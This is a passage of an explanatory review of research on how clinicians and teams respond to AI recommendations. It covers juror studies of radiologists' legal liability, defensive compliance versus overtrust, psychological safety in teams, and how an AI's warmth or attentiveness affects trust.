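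*Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, used cases closer to a flag on a scan. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the problem and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

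In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the extra blame, which Bernstein and his co-authors call an "AI penalty", came from having disagreed with a correct AI.

The penalty lowers the blame threshold, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a radiologist would otherwise order a follow-up for any finding she thought more than 20% likely to be real. If her expected blame for missing a real finding rises in proportion to the share of jurors who side with the patient, that blame increases by about a third, and her threshold drops from 20% to about 16%. A threshold of 50% would drop to about 43%. This calculation assumes that blame for needless follow-ups stays the same, which the study can't test because all of its cases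 involve a missed finding and none involves a false alarm.

Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned this figure, called the false omission rate. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". If so, jurors overtrust the AI, and a clinician with well-calibrated trust may feel pressure to act as if she shared their view.

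### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), largely the same team tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected the blame. In its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding dangerous and suffered permanent brain damage.

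Half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other half learned that she had read it twice, before and after. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75%) decided that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. That 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI. Comparisons between separate samples are rough, but reading twice may remove most of the AI penalty.

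The experiment doesn't show why a double reading reduced blame. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort of a second reading, or for forming her own opinion before she saw the flag. If the credit was for forming her own opinion first, a radiologist could earn it in less time by reading the scan once without AI and then glancing at the flag. According to AJMC (2026), the news site of a managed care journal, nobody yet knows whether a double reading reduces blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

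Baird, a co-author of both studies, believes that such biases already affect radiologists. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He adds that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-ups. He may well be right, but the studies measured jurors' opinions of a fictitious radiologist and did not test how radiologists make decisions.

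### The cost of being corrected

Accepting a correct flag may reveal that a clinician missed something, but the formula assumed that she would escape blame entirely. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients having a leg scan for a blood clot. Participants watched a video of a technician who made either two errors or none. He checked his work using a reference book, an AI he consulted, or an AI that monitored him automatically. He always corrected his errors, and the scan always succeeded.

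Kim and colleagues combined these results with data from 157 people in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, which used a similar design with academic advisors. The experts' errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including trust, perceived expertise and willingness to use that person again. Among the 219 people who saw an AI, the errors had no detectable effect on trust in the AI or in the human-AI team.

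The AI was always correct, so it isn't surprising that it kept people's trust. The researchers also didn't test whether the errors affected trust in the human significantly more than trust in the AI. They measured trust rather than blame, and the advising study also inferred who people held responsible from their trust ratings. The results do suggest that a visible error damages an expert's reputation even when the outcome is good.

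This penalty makes complying slightly less attractive. If the clinician loses s by accepting a correct flag, the threshold becomes Bc/(Bc + Bo − s). With Bc = 1, Bo = 4 and s = 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so she would still follow many flags she doubted. The penalty may also depend on how the AI is used. People in the medical study rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 when the AI monitored him automatically and 4.61 when he used the reference book, so AI oversight didn't in itself make him look less competent.

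*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) offers limited evidence on whether a clinician who follows an AI can shift some of the blame onto it. When decision-makers followed advice to behave prosocially, observers assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one (average scores of 37.5 and 35.0). But they didn't punish decision-makers less when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI.

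### What physicians say about legal risk

Clinicians can act only on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame a jury would assign. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians.

 

Mansi and Riedl asked physicians to imagine choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient with the help of an AI. They asked broad questions about confidence and mistakes, and did not mention the law, to avoid prompting legal answers.

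One physician worried about having to document each acceptance or rejection of the AI's advice, because a lawyer might later ask why they had rejected a recommendation and how well they knew the relevant guidelines. Another said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability", and felt more comfortable prescribing a drug after speaking to the patient's specialist or recording that they had read the specialist's notes. Physicians could come to use AI recommendations for the same purpose, as a second opinion on file.

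Other interviews suggest that only some clinicians think this way. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool. Two others thought AI could strengthen their legal position by documenting the reasons for a decision. In the psychiatry study *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from an AI recommendation.

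Mansi and Riedl also cite earlier research finding that physicians misjudge their legal risk even as they change their practice to reduce it, and that policy changes did little to alter their perceptions. To reduce defensive compliance, a hospital might therefore have to change what clinicians believe about blame as well as the rules.

### When rejecting the AI seems safer

Most of the physicians whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would completely disregard an AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The formula that explains defensive compliance also explains this opposite behavior. If wrong compliance brings four times as much blame as a wrong override, the threshold for complying is 0.8, so a physician who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right will reject its advice. She might look skeptical to an observer, even though she trusts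 the AI more than her own answer.

Mansi and Riedl suggest that physicians who expect blame for disregarding an AI may hesitate to use their own judgment, while those who expect to be responsible whatever they do may ignore the AI altogether. One psychiatrist in the interviews on psychiatry also expected to be responsible regardless, saying that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

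The type of decision probably matters too, because following a wrong flag on a scan usually leads to another test, while a wrong dose can injure the patient directly. But participants in the chemotherapy experiments didn't judge physicians more favourably for rejecting an unusual dose. Physicians who reject such advice to avoid blame may overestimate how much that helps.

In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, an interview study in India and Singapore, some physicians thought that clinicians were responsible if they could override the AI, but that the hospital would share responsibility if it made the system mandatory. On this view, clinicians would be blamed less for following wrong advice from a mandatory system, so they would need less trust in it to comply.

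Liability may lead physicians to use AI too little or too much, depending on its level. In the mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians may underuse AI at intermediate levels because they worry about being liable. At high levels they may overuse it, because liability also gives the AI's maker a stronger incentive to improve its accuracy. The model shows that this pattern is possible but isn't evidence that it occurs in hospitals.

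### From motive to behaviour

The juror studies show that clinicians have a motive to comply defensively, but not that they act on it. Tacconelli and colleagues note that physicians don't mechanically base treatment choices on how others would judge their liability. The researchers think the law may instead influence physicians indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

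Radiologists who use AI to detect brain bleeds would be good candidates for defensive compliance, since they face the situation in the mock trials. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. One-third of the radiologists agreed that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the system's benefits. But these answers are about attitudes and don't show how often the radiologists reported a bleed or asked for another scan because of an alert they doubted.

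People who follow wrong advice may trust it too much rather than fear blame. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The radiologists were taking a reading test, not treating patients, so overtrust explains the results at least as well as fear of a lawsuit.

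People may also dislike going against a recommendation even when nobody would blame them. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* cites a 2022 paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, who propose that decision-makers may treat an algorithm's recommendation as the default and be reluctant to depart from it for that reason alone.

There is little direct evidence that fear of blame makes people follow an AI they doubt. A few older experiments varied accountability, and their results suggest, if anything, that it makes people check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may have been more careful to begin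 with.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. In an Arizona State University thesis on accountability, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on how it affects work with automation.

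These experiments don't rule out defensive compliance, because people can be held accountable without being blamed more for one kind of mistake than the other. Someone held equally accountable for both has a threshold of 0.5 and a good reason to check. Defensive compliance requires people to be blamed more for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly complying with it, so an experiment has to create that difference to test for it.

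### Telling fear from overtrust

When an AI flags a possible problem, a clinician who complies out of fear of blame and one who overtrusts the AI will both order the same follow-up scan. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask each for a private estimate of the chance that the flag is correct, before either makes a decision that others will see. The overtrusting clinician would give a high estimate, while the defensive one would give a low estimate and comply anyway.

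A clinician's private estimate that a flag is probably wrong isn't enough to show that she followed it to avoid blame, because she may reasonably follow it if a missed tumour would be much worse than a needless scan. The researcher would also have to vary the blame while keeping the flags and the patients the same. For example, the researcher could tell some clinicians that nobody will see their decisions, and others that a committee will review every case in which they overrode a correct flag.

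| | Private estimate that a doubtful flag is correct | Decision when nobody will see it | Decision when a committee reviews wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | High | Accepts | Accepts |
| Defensive compliance | Low | Rejects | Accepts |
| Acceptance for the patient's sake | Low | Accepts | Accepts |
| Blanket skepticism | Low | Rejects | Rejects |

Review could also make clinicians more careful, as accountability seems to have done in the combat task, so the researcher would need to measure acceptance of correct and wrong flags separately. If review only makes clinicians afraid to override a flag, they would accept more of both, because their criterion would fall while their sensitivity stayed the same. If review makes them check last year's scans, clinicians who had accepted 50% of correct flags and 16% of wrong ones might accept 84% of correct flags and still 16% of wrong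 ones, which would raise their sensitivity from about 1 to about 2.

A third group, whose reviewers scrutinize needless follow-ups equally, would show whether the effect comes from uneven blame or from review in general. Hospitals could run a weaker version of the test when they start storing AI findings permanently. If clinicians then accept more wrong flags while their private estimates stay the same, the record is probably influencing them.

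## Psychological safety: who feels free to reject the AI's output

A clinician may follow an AI flag she doubts, even when no lawyer or committee will review her decision, because she doesn't want to look foolish in front of a colleague. Whether she feels free to say "I think the system is wrong" depends partly on her psychological safety, the belief that nobody will embarrass or punish her for speaking up. Most of what researchers know about this belief comes from all-human teams.

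### Edmondson's study of work teams

In a 1996 study of hospital teams, Edmondson found that nurses in the same hospital had very different beliefs about what would happen if they reported a medication error. A nurse in one team said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse in another team said, "You get put on trial!" Some teams discussed their errors and looked for ways to avoid repeating them, while members of other teams kept quiet.

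Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company tested whether such beliefs affect how well teams work. She expected psychological safety to encourage asking for help, seeking feedback, discussing errors and trying things out, which she called learning behaviour, and she expected this behaviour to improve performance. Feeling safe doesn't serve customers by itself, so a team that feels safe but never discusses its mistakes should gain little.

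In Edmondson's study, teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which accounted for the link between safety and performance. Edmondson also measured team efficacy, the members' shared belief that their team can produce good results. Once she took safety into account, efficacy no longer predicted learning behaviour. But she studied existing teams without changing how safe their members felt, so part of the link could come from performance affecting safety. People may find it easier to talk about mistakes in a team that is doing well.

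Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, because members of a close-knit team may be reluctant to disagree with one another. A radiology department where everyone gets along and nobody questions the scan-reading system could be cohesive without being psychologically safe. Psychological safety also doesn't mean that members can do whatever they like or that they are always cheerful. Learning behaviour takes time, and Edmondson accepts that it may make a team less efficient at highly routine work. For example, if the clinician and her colleague debated every flag, they would not finish the day's scans.

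Edmondson introduced a seven-item survey scale to measure the belief. People answer individually, but she regarded safety as a property of the team only if its members gave similar answers. She expected them to agree because they work under the same conditions and see how the team treats people who make mistakes. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used 11 statements based on her framework, including "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake" and "It is easy to ask a member of this team for help".

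None of those 11 statements mentions AI. A team could score highly because its members admit their own mistakes, even if they rarely question the AI. To find out whether people feel free to reject an AI's output, a researcher would have to ask them directly, for example whether they could overrule it in front of the team without anyone thinking less of them.

### Three meanings of feeling safe

Researchers who study how people feel around AI systems and robots use the idea of safety in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

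| Meaning | What a person might fear | A question about it |
|---|---|---|
| A team climate for speaking up | Colleagues or managers will embarrass or punish her | Could you tell your team that the AI is wrong? |
| Ease with the AI itself | The AI will judge her or reveal what she tells it | Could you tell the AI about a mistake you made? |
| Feeling unthreatened by a robot | The robot will hurt or unsettle her | Are you comfortable with the robot beside you? |

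*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) offers evidence about how comfortable people feel with AI itself. The study followed 24 people who used systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Seventeen said they felt safer from judgment, or from having their private information shared, with AI than with people. One said that an AI "can't form opinions about you". The share would probably be lower among people in general, because all 24 participants already used AI for emotional support.

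Thirteen of the 24 also described stigma or conflict with other people over their use of AI. One participant felt "kind of stupid speaking to a robot" about feelings and imagined how embarrassing it would be if others saw the conversation. So people who are comfortable with an AI can still worry about what others will think of them for using it. Similarly, a clinician might freely challenge a system's answer when she is alone with it, then not mention her doubts at the morning meeting.

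Studies of robots use the term differently again. In 2012, Kamide and colleagues published a scale for the psychological safety of humanoid robots. Its 33 items cover performance, humanness, acceptance, harmlessness, toughness and agency. *Psychological Safety Scale*, a review in the Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database, rates the scale at 54%. The reviewers found that Kamide and colleagues had not defined what they were measuring or reported a test of the scale's validity. Since performance is one of the six factors, a robot might score well partly because it seems good at its job.

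A person's answers to the three questions in the table can differ. A nurse might dislike standing near a robot that lifts patients but feel free to tell her team so. Another might feel comfortable with the robot but keep quiet when it makes a mistake because her manager chose it. Only team climate bears directly on whether people feel free to reject an AI's output in front of others.

### Can an AI make rejection unsafe?

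When a clinician rejects a flag from a scan-reading AI, the social risk comes from the people who might learn of her decision and gossip about her or demote her. If nobody else finds out, she may worry about the patient, but she has no social penalty to fear. The AI can raise or lower the social risk by changing what those people know about her decision and how they interpret it.

An AI can make a clinician's disagreement with it visible to her colleagues. A colleague who glances at a scan might never notice a spot on his own, but if the AI has marked it, he can see that she rejected the mark. A stored record can also expose her to legal blame, but a colleague's doubtful look may be enough to influence her.

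The system's reputation also affects how free clinicians feel to reject its output. A clinician may look careless if she overrules a system that her department believes is nearly always right, or gullible if she follows one that they consider a nuisance. Colleagues may also read her decision as a comment on whoever introduced the system. If the head of radiology spent two years persuading the hospital to buy it, a junior doctor who says that it confuses scars with tumours may seem to be criticising her judgment.

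In each case, a manager or colleague could remove much of the risk without changing the AI. The head of radiology could ask for examples of the system's mistakes, or the hospital could stop comparing clinicians by how often they override it. Making the system's messages more polite would do little for a clinician whose manager treats every override as insubordination. The AI's manner may still matter. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that psychological safety in teams differed between supportive and contrarian AI personas.

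The participant who felt stupid talking to a robot traced the feeling to other people, whose perception "becomes my thought". If that is typical, people may feel embarrassed even when they are alone with a machine because they imagine others watching, and a private setting won't always make them feel free. We can't tell from a single interview how common this is.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Edmondson argued that people are likely to reveal errors when they believe both that their team won't reject them and that it can make good use of the information. A clinician may feel safe saying that the system is wrong but not bother because nobody fixed the last three faults she reported, and reassuring her that she won't get into trouble wouldn't address that.

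### When teammates trust the same AI differently

People who share an AI may disagree about how far to trust it, so a decision to reject its output can also be a disagreement with a teammate. Nols and colleagues set out three propositions about such teams:

1. Members of the same team trust the same AI to different degrees.
2. The effect of the team's trust on how it works depends on both the level of trust and its dispersion, meaning how much members differ.
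3. Psychological safety reduces the harm that large differences in trust might otherwise do.

A simple example shows why an average is not enough. Suppose three clinicians rate their trust in a scan-reading system from 1 to 7. In one department the ratings are 4, 4 and 4, and in another they are 1, 4 and 7. Both have a mean of 4. The sample standard deviation, a common measure of dispersion, is

s = √[Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1)]

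where x is each rating and n is the number of people. In the first department every rating equals the mean, so s is 0. In the second, the squared differences from the mean are 9, 0 and 9. They add up to 18, which gives 9 when divided by 2, and the square root of 9 is 3.

When the system marks a doubtful spot, the clinicians in the first department all start with moderate trust in the system, while in the second, one clinician is inclined to order a follow-up scan at once and another to ignore the mark. A researcher who reported only the means would miss this difference and treat the two departments as equally trusting.

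Nols and colleagues expect differences in how much members trust the AI to make it harder for a team to agree, and to lead to conflict and worse decisions. They cite research on human teams in which large differences in trust were associated with poorer performance. Members may also start monitoring one another more closely. If everyone trusts the AI to a similar degree, Nols and colleagues expect the team to be more confident in its decisions.

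Confidence is useful only if the shared level of trust is about right. A department with ratings of 7, 7 and 7 has no dispersion, but if the system performs badly on children's lungs, nobody is likely to question its flags. A clinician who rates the system at 1 might be the only person who has noticed the problem. Nols and colleagues recognise that such differences can be valuable, because people with conflicting views may each know something the others don't.

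Their third proposition concerns whether team members share what they know. When psychological safety is high, the doubtful clinician can explain that she has seen the system mistake scars for tumours, and the enthusiastic one can describe a tumour that it caught and he missed. Their opinions may then move closer together, but even if they don't, the team will have more information. When safety is low, both may keep their reasons to themselves, so the difference in trust persists and nobody learns from it. Nols and colleagues take the idea from research on human teams, which found that disagreement generally lowers performance but can improve it when members feel safe.

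The proposition can be written as an equation. Let Q be the quality of a team's decisions, D the dispersion of trust and S the team's psychological safety, measured from some low starting level:

Q = a + bD + cS + d(D × S)

Each extra unit of dispersion changes quality by b + dS. Under the proposition, b is negative and d is positive, so dispersion does harm when safety is low and does less harm as safety rises. With invented values of −2 for b and 1 for d, a unit of dispersion lowers quality by 2 when S is 0 and by 1 when S is 1. It has no effect when S is 2 and raises quality when S is higher. Nols and colleagues leave open whether high safety would make differences in trust beneficial or only harmless.

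The paper proposes that psychological safety acts as a buffer but does not test this. It contains no data from human-AI teams and describes the role of psychological safety in such teams as largely unexplored. A test would need many teams, because each team provides only one value of D and one of S. It would also have to record whether the AI was right. Otherwise, a team that quickly agreed to follow a wrong flag might look better than one that argued and then rejected it.

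The standard deviation also doesn't show who holds each opinion. A clinician whose rating is 1 can reject a flag without much fear if she runs the department. Rejecting it is much riskier if she is the most junior person in the room and her manager's rating is 7, even though the set of ratings is the same.

### Psychological safety and the adoption of AI

Reich and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of one multinational consulting firm to see whether psychological safety was linked to AI use. Of these employees, 1,256 (56%) said they used AI tools in their regular workflow. For every additional point on the psychological safety score, the odds that an employee used AI were about 30% higher (odds ratio 1.30, 95% CI 1.13 to 1.49).

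Odds are the number of users for every non-user. If a typical employee has a 56% chance of using AI, the odds are about 1.26. Multiplying them by 1.30 gives 1.63, so someone who scores a full point higher has a chance of about 62%. A full point is a large difference, because the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.61. An employee one standard deviation above the average would have a chance of about 60%.

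Among employees who already used AI, those who felt psychologically safer did not use it significantly more often and had not been using it for significantly longer. A one-point difference in safety was associated with a difference of 0.08 on a six-point scale of frequency and 0.01 on a six-point scale of duration. The upper limits of the confidence intervals were 0.18 and 0.12, so a large effect on either is unlikely. The link between safety and adoption also did not differ significantly by seniority, experience or region.

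Reich and colleagues suggest that people take a social risk when they first try an unfamiliar tool, since they may have to ask basic questions or reveal that they don't understand it. Once the tool is part of their routine, its usefulness may matter more. They contrast their result with a 2025 study by Shen and others in which teachers with more psychological safety were more likely to want to continue using AI. Teachers may face more scrutiny, for instance from parents who object to AI-assisted marking. That study also measured teachers' intentions rather than their behavior.

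The paper describes the survey's safety questions as having seven response options, but a note to its table of average scores refers to a five-point scale. The overall average of 3.91 would mean most employees felt fairly safe if the scale had five points, but would fall just below the middle if it had seven. This inconsistency makes it hard to say how safe these employees felt, or how much a one-point difference means.

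All the answers came from one firm at one time. People who feel safe may be more willing to try AI, but people who are confident with technology may also feel safer at work and use more AI. The analysis did not control for that confidence or for whether employees found AI useful. Two of the six authors, including the lead author, work for the consultancy Avanade, and a third for the technology company Kyndryl. Such companies have a commercial interest in how businesses adopt AI, so independent confirmation would be useful. The subtitle calls psychological safety "the key to AI transformation", but the paper compares its effect to those of secondary influences on adoption.

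Even a much stronger link would be little evidence that people feel free to reject an AI's output. The survey would count a consultant as an adopter if she uses AI every day because her manager expects it, even if she never dares to say in a meeting that its figures look wrong. A colleague who refuses to use AI and tells everyone why would count as a non-adopter, though he is the one who has shown that he feels free to reject it.

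Measuring that freedom would require observing how people respond to wrong output in front of others. For example, a researcher could give clinicians comparable sets of AI flags to judge alone and with the head of radiology watching. If they rejected 60% of wrong flags alone and 40% while she watched, her presence would be suppressing some justified objections. The researcher would also need to record their responses to correct flags, as in a test for defensive compliance.

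### When an AI conveys a junior's views

An AI could in principle make dissent safer by expressing it for someone who is afraid to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in South Korea, split into 24 groups of four. In each group, they randomly assigned one person to be a junior and the other three to be seniors. The groups used a text chat to discuss which employee to promote or which contractor to hire. The chat labelled every message as coming from a senior, a junior or the AI.

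The researchers gave seniors and juniors different instructions so that they would disagree. Seniors were told to protect the company's stability and usually preferred a safe, proven option, while juniors were told to prove their worth through bold decisions and usually preferred a riskier one. Juniors believed the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay, and at the end the seniors decided whether to give them a bonus, but everyone actually received the same amount.

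Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view at regular intervals. In the other 12, the junior could send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The AI still posted its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell which messages had come from the junior. The seniors didn't know that the private channel existed.

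Lee and colleagues expected this channel to make juniors feel safer. Instead, their average psychological safety was lowest when they used it.

| Juniors' average answers | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also conveyed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

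The fall in psychological safety with the private channel was statistically significant. Juniors also typed more when they had the channel, but did not send more messages. The difference in typing was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Seniors felt safe in all three versions.

Interviews suggest an explanation. Seniors often paid little attention to the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing if the seniors ignored the AI's own argument, but when the AI posted the junior's argument, the junior watched three seniors dismiss it and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. One junior had hoped that the AI would help their opinion gain recognition and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

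The channel also created more work for juniors, who had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, and then wait for its next turn to post. Some disliked how the AI rephrased their ideas, and one wondered who would be responsible if an AI message changed the decision. These difficulties may explain part of the fall in psychological safety. A further experiment could separate them from the effect of being ignored by using the same channel but requiring the seniors to respond to every AI message.

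Counterarguments from the AI alone had better results. Juniors' psychological safety stayed roughly the same, but they felt less marginalized and were more satisfied with the final decision. One junior said that because the AI also disagreed with the seniors, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". Still, about 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Another junior thought the AI did nothing to relieve the pressure on juniors and that groups might as well decide without it.

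That comment fits the view that the risk comes from the people with power. The AI had no control over the juniors' pay, and adding it to the chat didn't change who did. The experiment also shows how unequal the freedom to reject an AI's output can be. The seniors dismissed the AI's messages without hesitation, sometimes unknowingly dismissing a colleague.

The results need confirmation in real workplaces. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, everyone was playing a role, and the researchers didn't measure how powerful participants felt. Relationships between juniors and seniors may also work differently in other countries. The juniors were disagreeing with people rather than with the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have felt free to tell their seniors that the AI was wrong.

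### Criticising text that nobody in the room wrote

People may find it easier to criticise an AI's work than a colleague's. Otsuka and Murai describe this in *Reconfiguring Collaboration* (in the conference volume *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*, edited by Hayama, 2025). They studied two groups using Mizmi, their tool for making sense of a collection of notes. Participants write down facts and ideas, and a language model suggests how to group these notes and writes a short statement about each set. The participants then discuss and edit the results.

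The tool's text often seemed slightly wrong, partly by design. The researchers had instructed the language model to suggest possibilities rather than state conclusions, and to point out surprising facts and hidden patterns. One participant liked that its output was "a bit off", because that gave people something to respond to. "It's not our own writing," he said. No one had to defend the text or worry about offending its author. Otsuka and Murai conclude that the tool's imperfections made participants feel safer saying what they thought.

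The evidence for this is slight. One group had two experienced facilitators and an interviewer, and the other had three participants and an interviewer. All were men in their thirties or forties. The researcher had known members of the second group professionally for about 5 to 10 years. Otsuka and Murai based their conclusion on interviews and did not use a psychological safety questionnaire. They also had no comparison group that discussed a colleague's text or a polished text from an AI, so they can't show that the imperfections made the difference.

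One participant's doubts suggest that social pressure had not disappeared. After an 11-hour session, he wasn't sure whether he had said some things just because of the atmosphere in the room, and he wanted to revisit the conclusions alone or with his family. People can criticise an AI freely and still find it hard to disagree with each other about what should replace its suggestions.

In both the workshops and the Korean experiment, people found AI text easy to challenge or ignore. This seems to have helped the workshop groups because none of them had a personal stake in what the AI wrote. It hurt the juniors in the experiment when the text presented as the AI's was secretly their own. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, the workshop participants were not competing for a bonus that their colleagues controlled.

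An AI flag on a scan falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody in the room wrote it, so a clinician can reject it without insulting an author. But if her colleague has just agreed with it, rejecting the flag also means contradicting him. A department could avoid this by having both of them write down their opinion of the flag before either speaks. The colleague could not then influence her first answer, although she might still give way in the discussion.

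### Advice for leaders

Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, advise managers on how to introduce AI. They warn that AI errors cause "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgment. A clinician who has followed a wrong flag might doubt the system's next flag and her own ability to judge it. The AI's lack of transparency makes this worse, because colleagues can't hold it to account or work out together what went wrong, as they could with a person.

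Seth and Edmondson recommend treating the introduction of AI as something the team has to learn together, rather than focusing only on how well the technology performs. They advise leaders to encourage experiments, show curiosity and admit that they make mistakes. They also advise leaders to agree with the team on how to handle failures that people can learn from, and to preserve contact between colleagues.

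The head of a radiology department might start a meeting by describing a correct AI flag she dismissed and a wrong one she followed. She could then ask others for examples and explain what the department will change as a result. Discussing both kinds of mistake would avoid suggesting that agreeing with the system is always the safe choice. Explaining what will change would also help people who stay silent because they expect nobody to act on what they say.

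This is advice, not evidence that the steps work. It is consistent with Edmondson's research on human teams, but a department that followed it would still need to check whether people rejected more of the AI's wrong flags without also rejecting more of its correct ones.

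## How the AI's warmth or disagreement changes the bond

Colleagues and managers strongly influence whether a clinician feels free to overrule an AI, but the AI's manner can also affect how she feels about it and about her team. A scan-reading system with a chat window might praise her careful reading before it mentions a spot she missed, or it might just contradict her. Its designers can also give it a name, a face or a friendly way of talking. Any of these could change her affective trust, which is trust based on felt warmth and care. That could make her more or less willing to accept the system's flags, even though a friendlier message gives her no new evidence about the spot.

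### An attentive robot that makes mistakes

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested whether a robot's attention to its human partner can make up for its poor performance. Eighty students each teamed up with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that carried the key to a coded message. The student and the dog took turns, and a hidden researcher controlled the dog.

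There were four versions of the dog. A competent dog led the student to useful cubes, while an incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise found nothing or stopped at useless ones. An attentive dog followed the student around, hopped about when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they found a useless one. An inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

Each student then solved nine visual puzzles with the same dog. For each puzzle, the dog stood beside one of four answers before the student chose. It was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on five of the harder ones. The researchers counted how often students chose the dog's wrong answers.

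Students who had worked with a competent dog followed its wrong answers about equally often whether or not it was attentive. Students who had worked with an incompetent dog followed its wrong answers more often if it was attentive (p = 0.05, at the usual cutoff for significance), and about as often as other students followed the competent dogs' wrong answers. Cognitive trust, measured by questionnaire, showed the same pattern more strongly (p < 0.001). Attentiveness also raised affective trust from 2.4 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect on it.

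Attention therefore sustained trust despite the errors. Students still seem to have noticed them, since they rated the incompetent dogs' ability at 5.5 on a nine-point scale and the competent dogs' at 7.0. In interviews, 68% of students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog described high trust in it, compared with 30% of those who had worked with the incompetent and inattentive one. One student trusted the attentive dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it". Others took its attention as a sign of advanced technology, or sympathised with its mistakes because they had missed cubes too.

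The extra trust went to the system that least warranted it, as in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, where warmth raised trust mainly in the less competent assistant.

The robot experiment reports how often students accepted wrong answers but not how often they accepted correct ones, so it can't show whether attention changed their sensitivity (their ability to tell the two apart). Correct answers would also have been a poor test, since most came on puzzles students could easily solve alone. Some students may have reached the same wrong answer as the dog independently, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between randomly assigned groups. Most likely, attention made students more willing to follow a bad adviser, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the dog was still learning and might be wrong.

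### A human name, face and way of talking

Banks and investment firms often give their chatbots human names and photos. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports an online experiment that varied these features with 1,256 people, most of them in the United States. Each participant asked a simulated adviser how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, and either the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156". It wrote in either a friendly, conversational style or a distant, procedural one.

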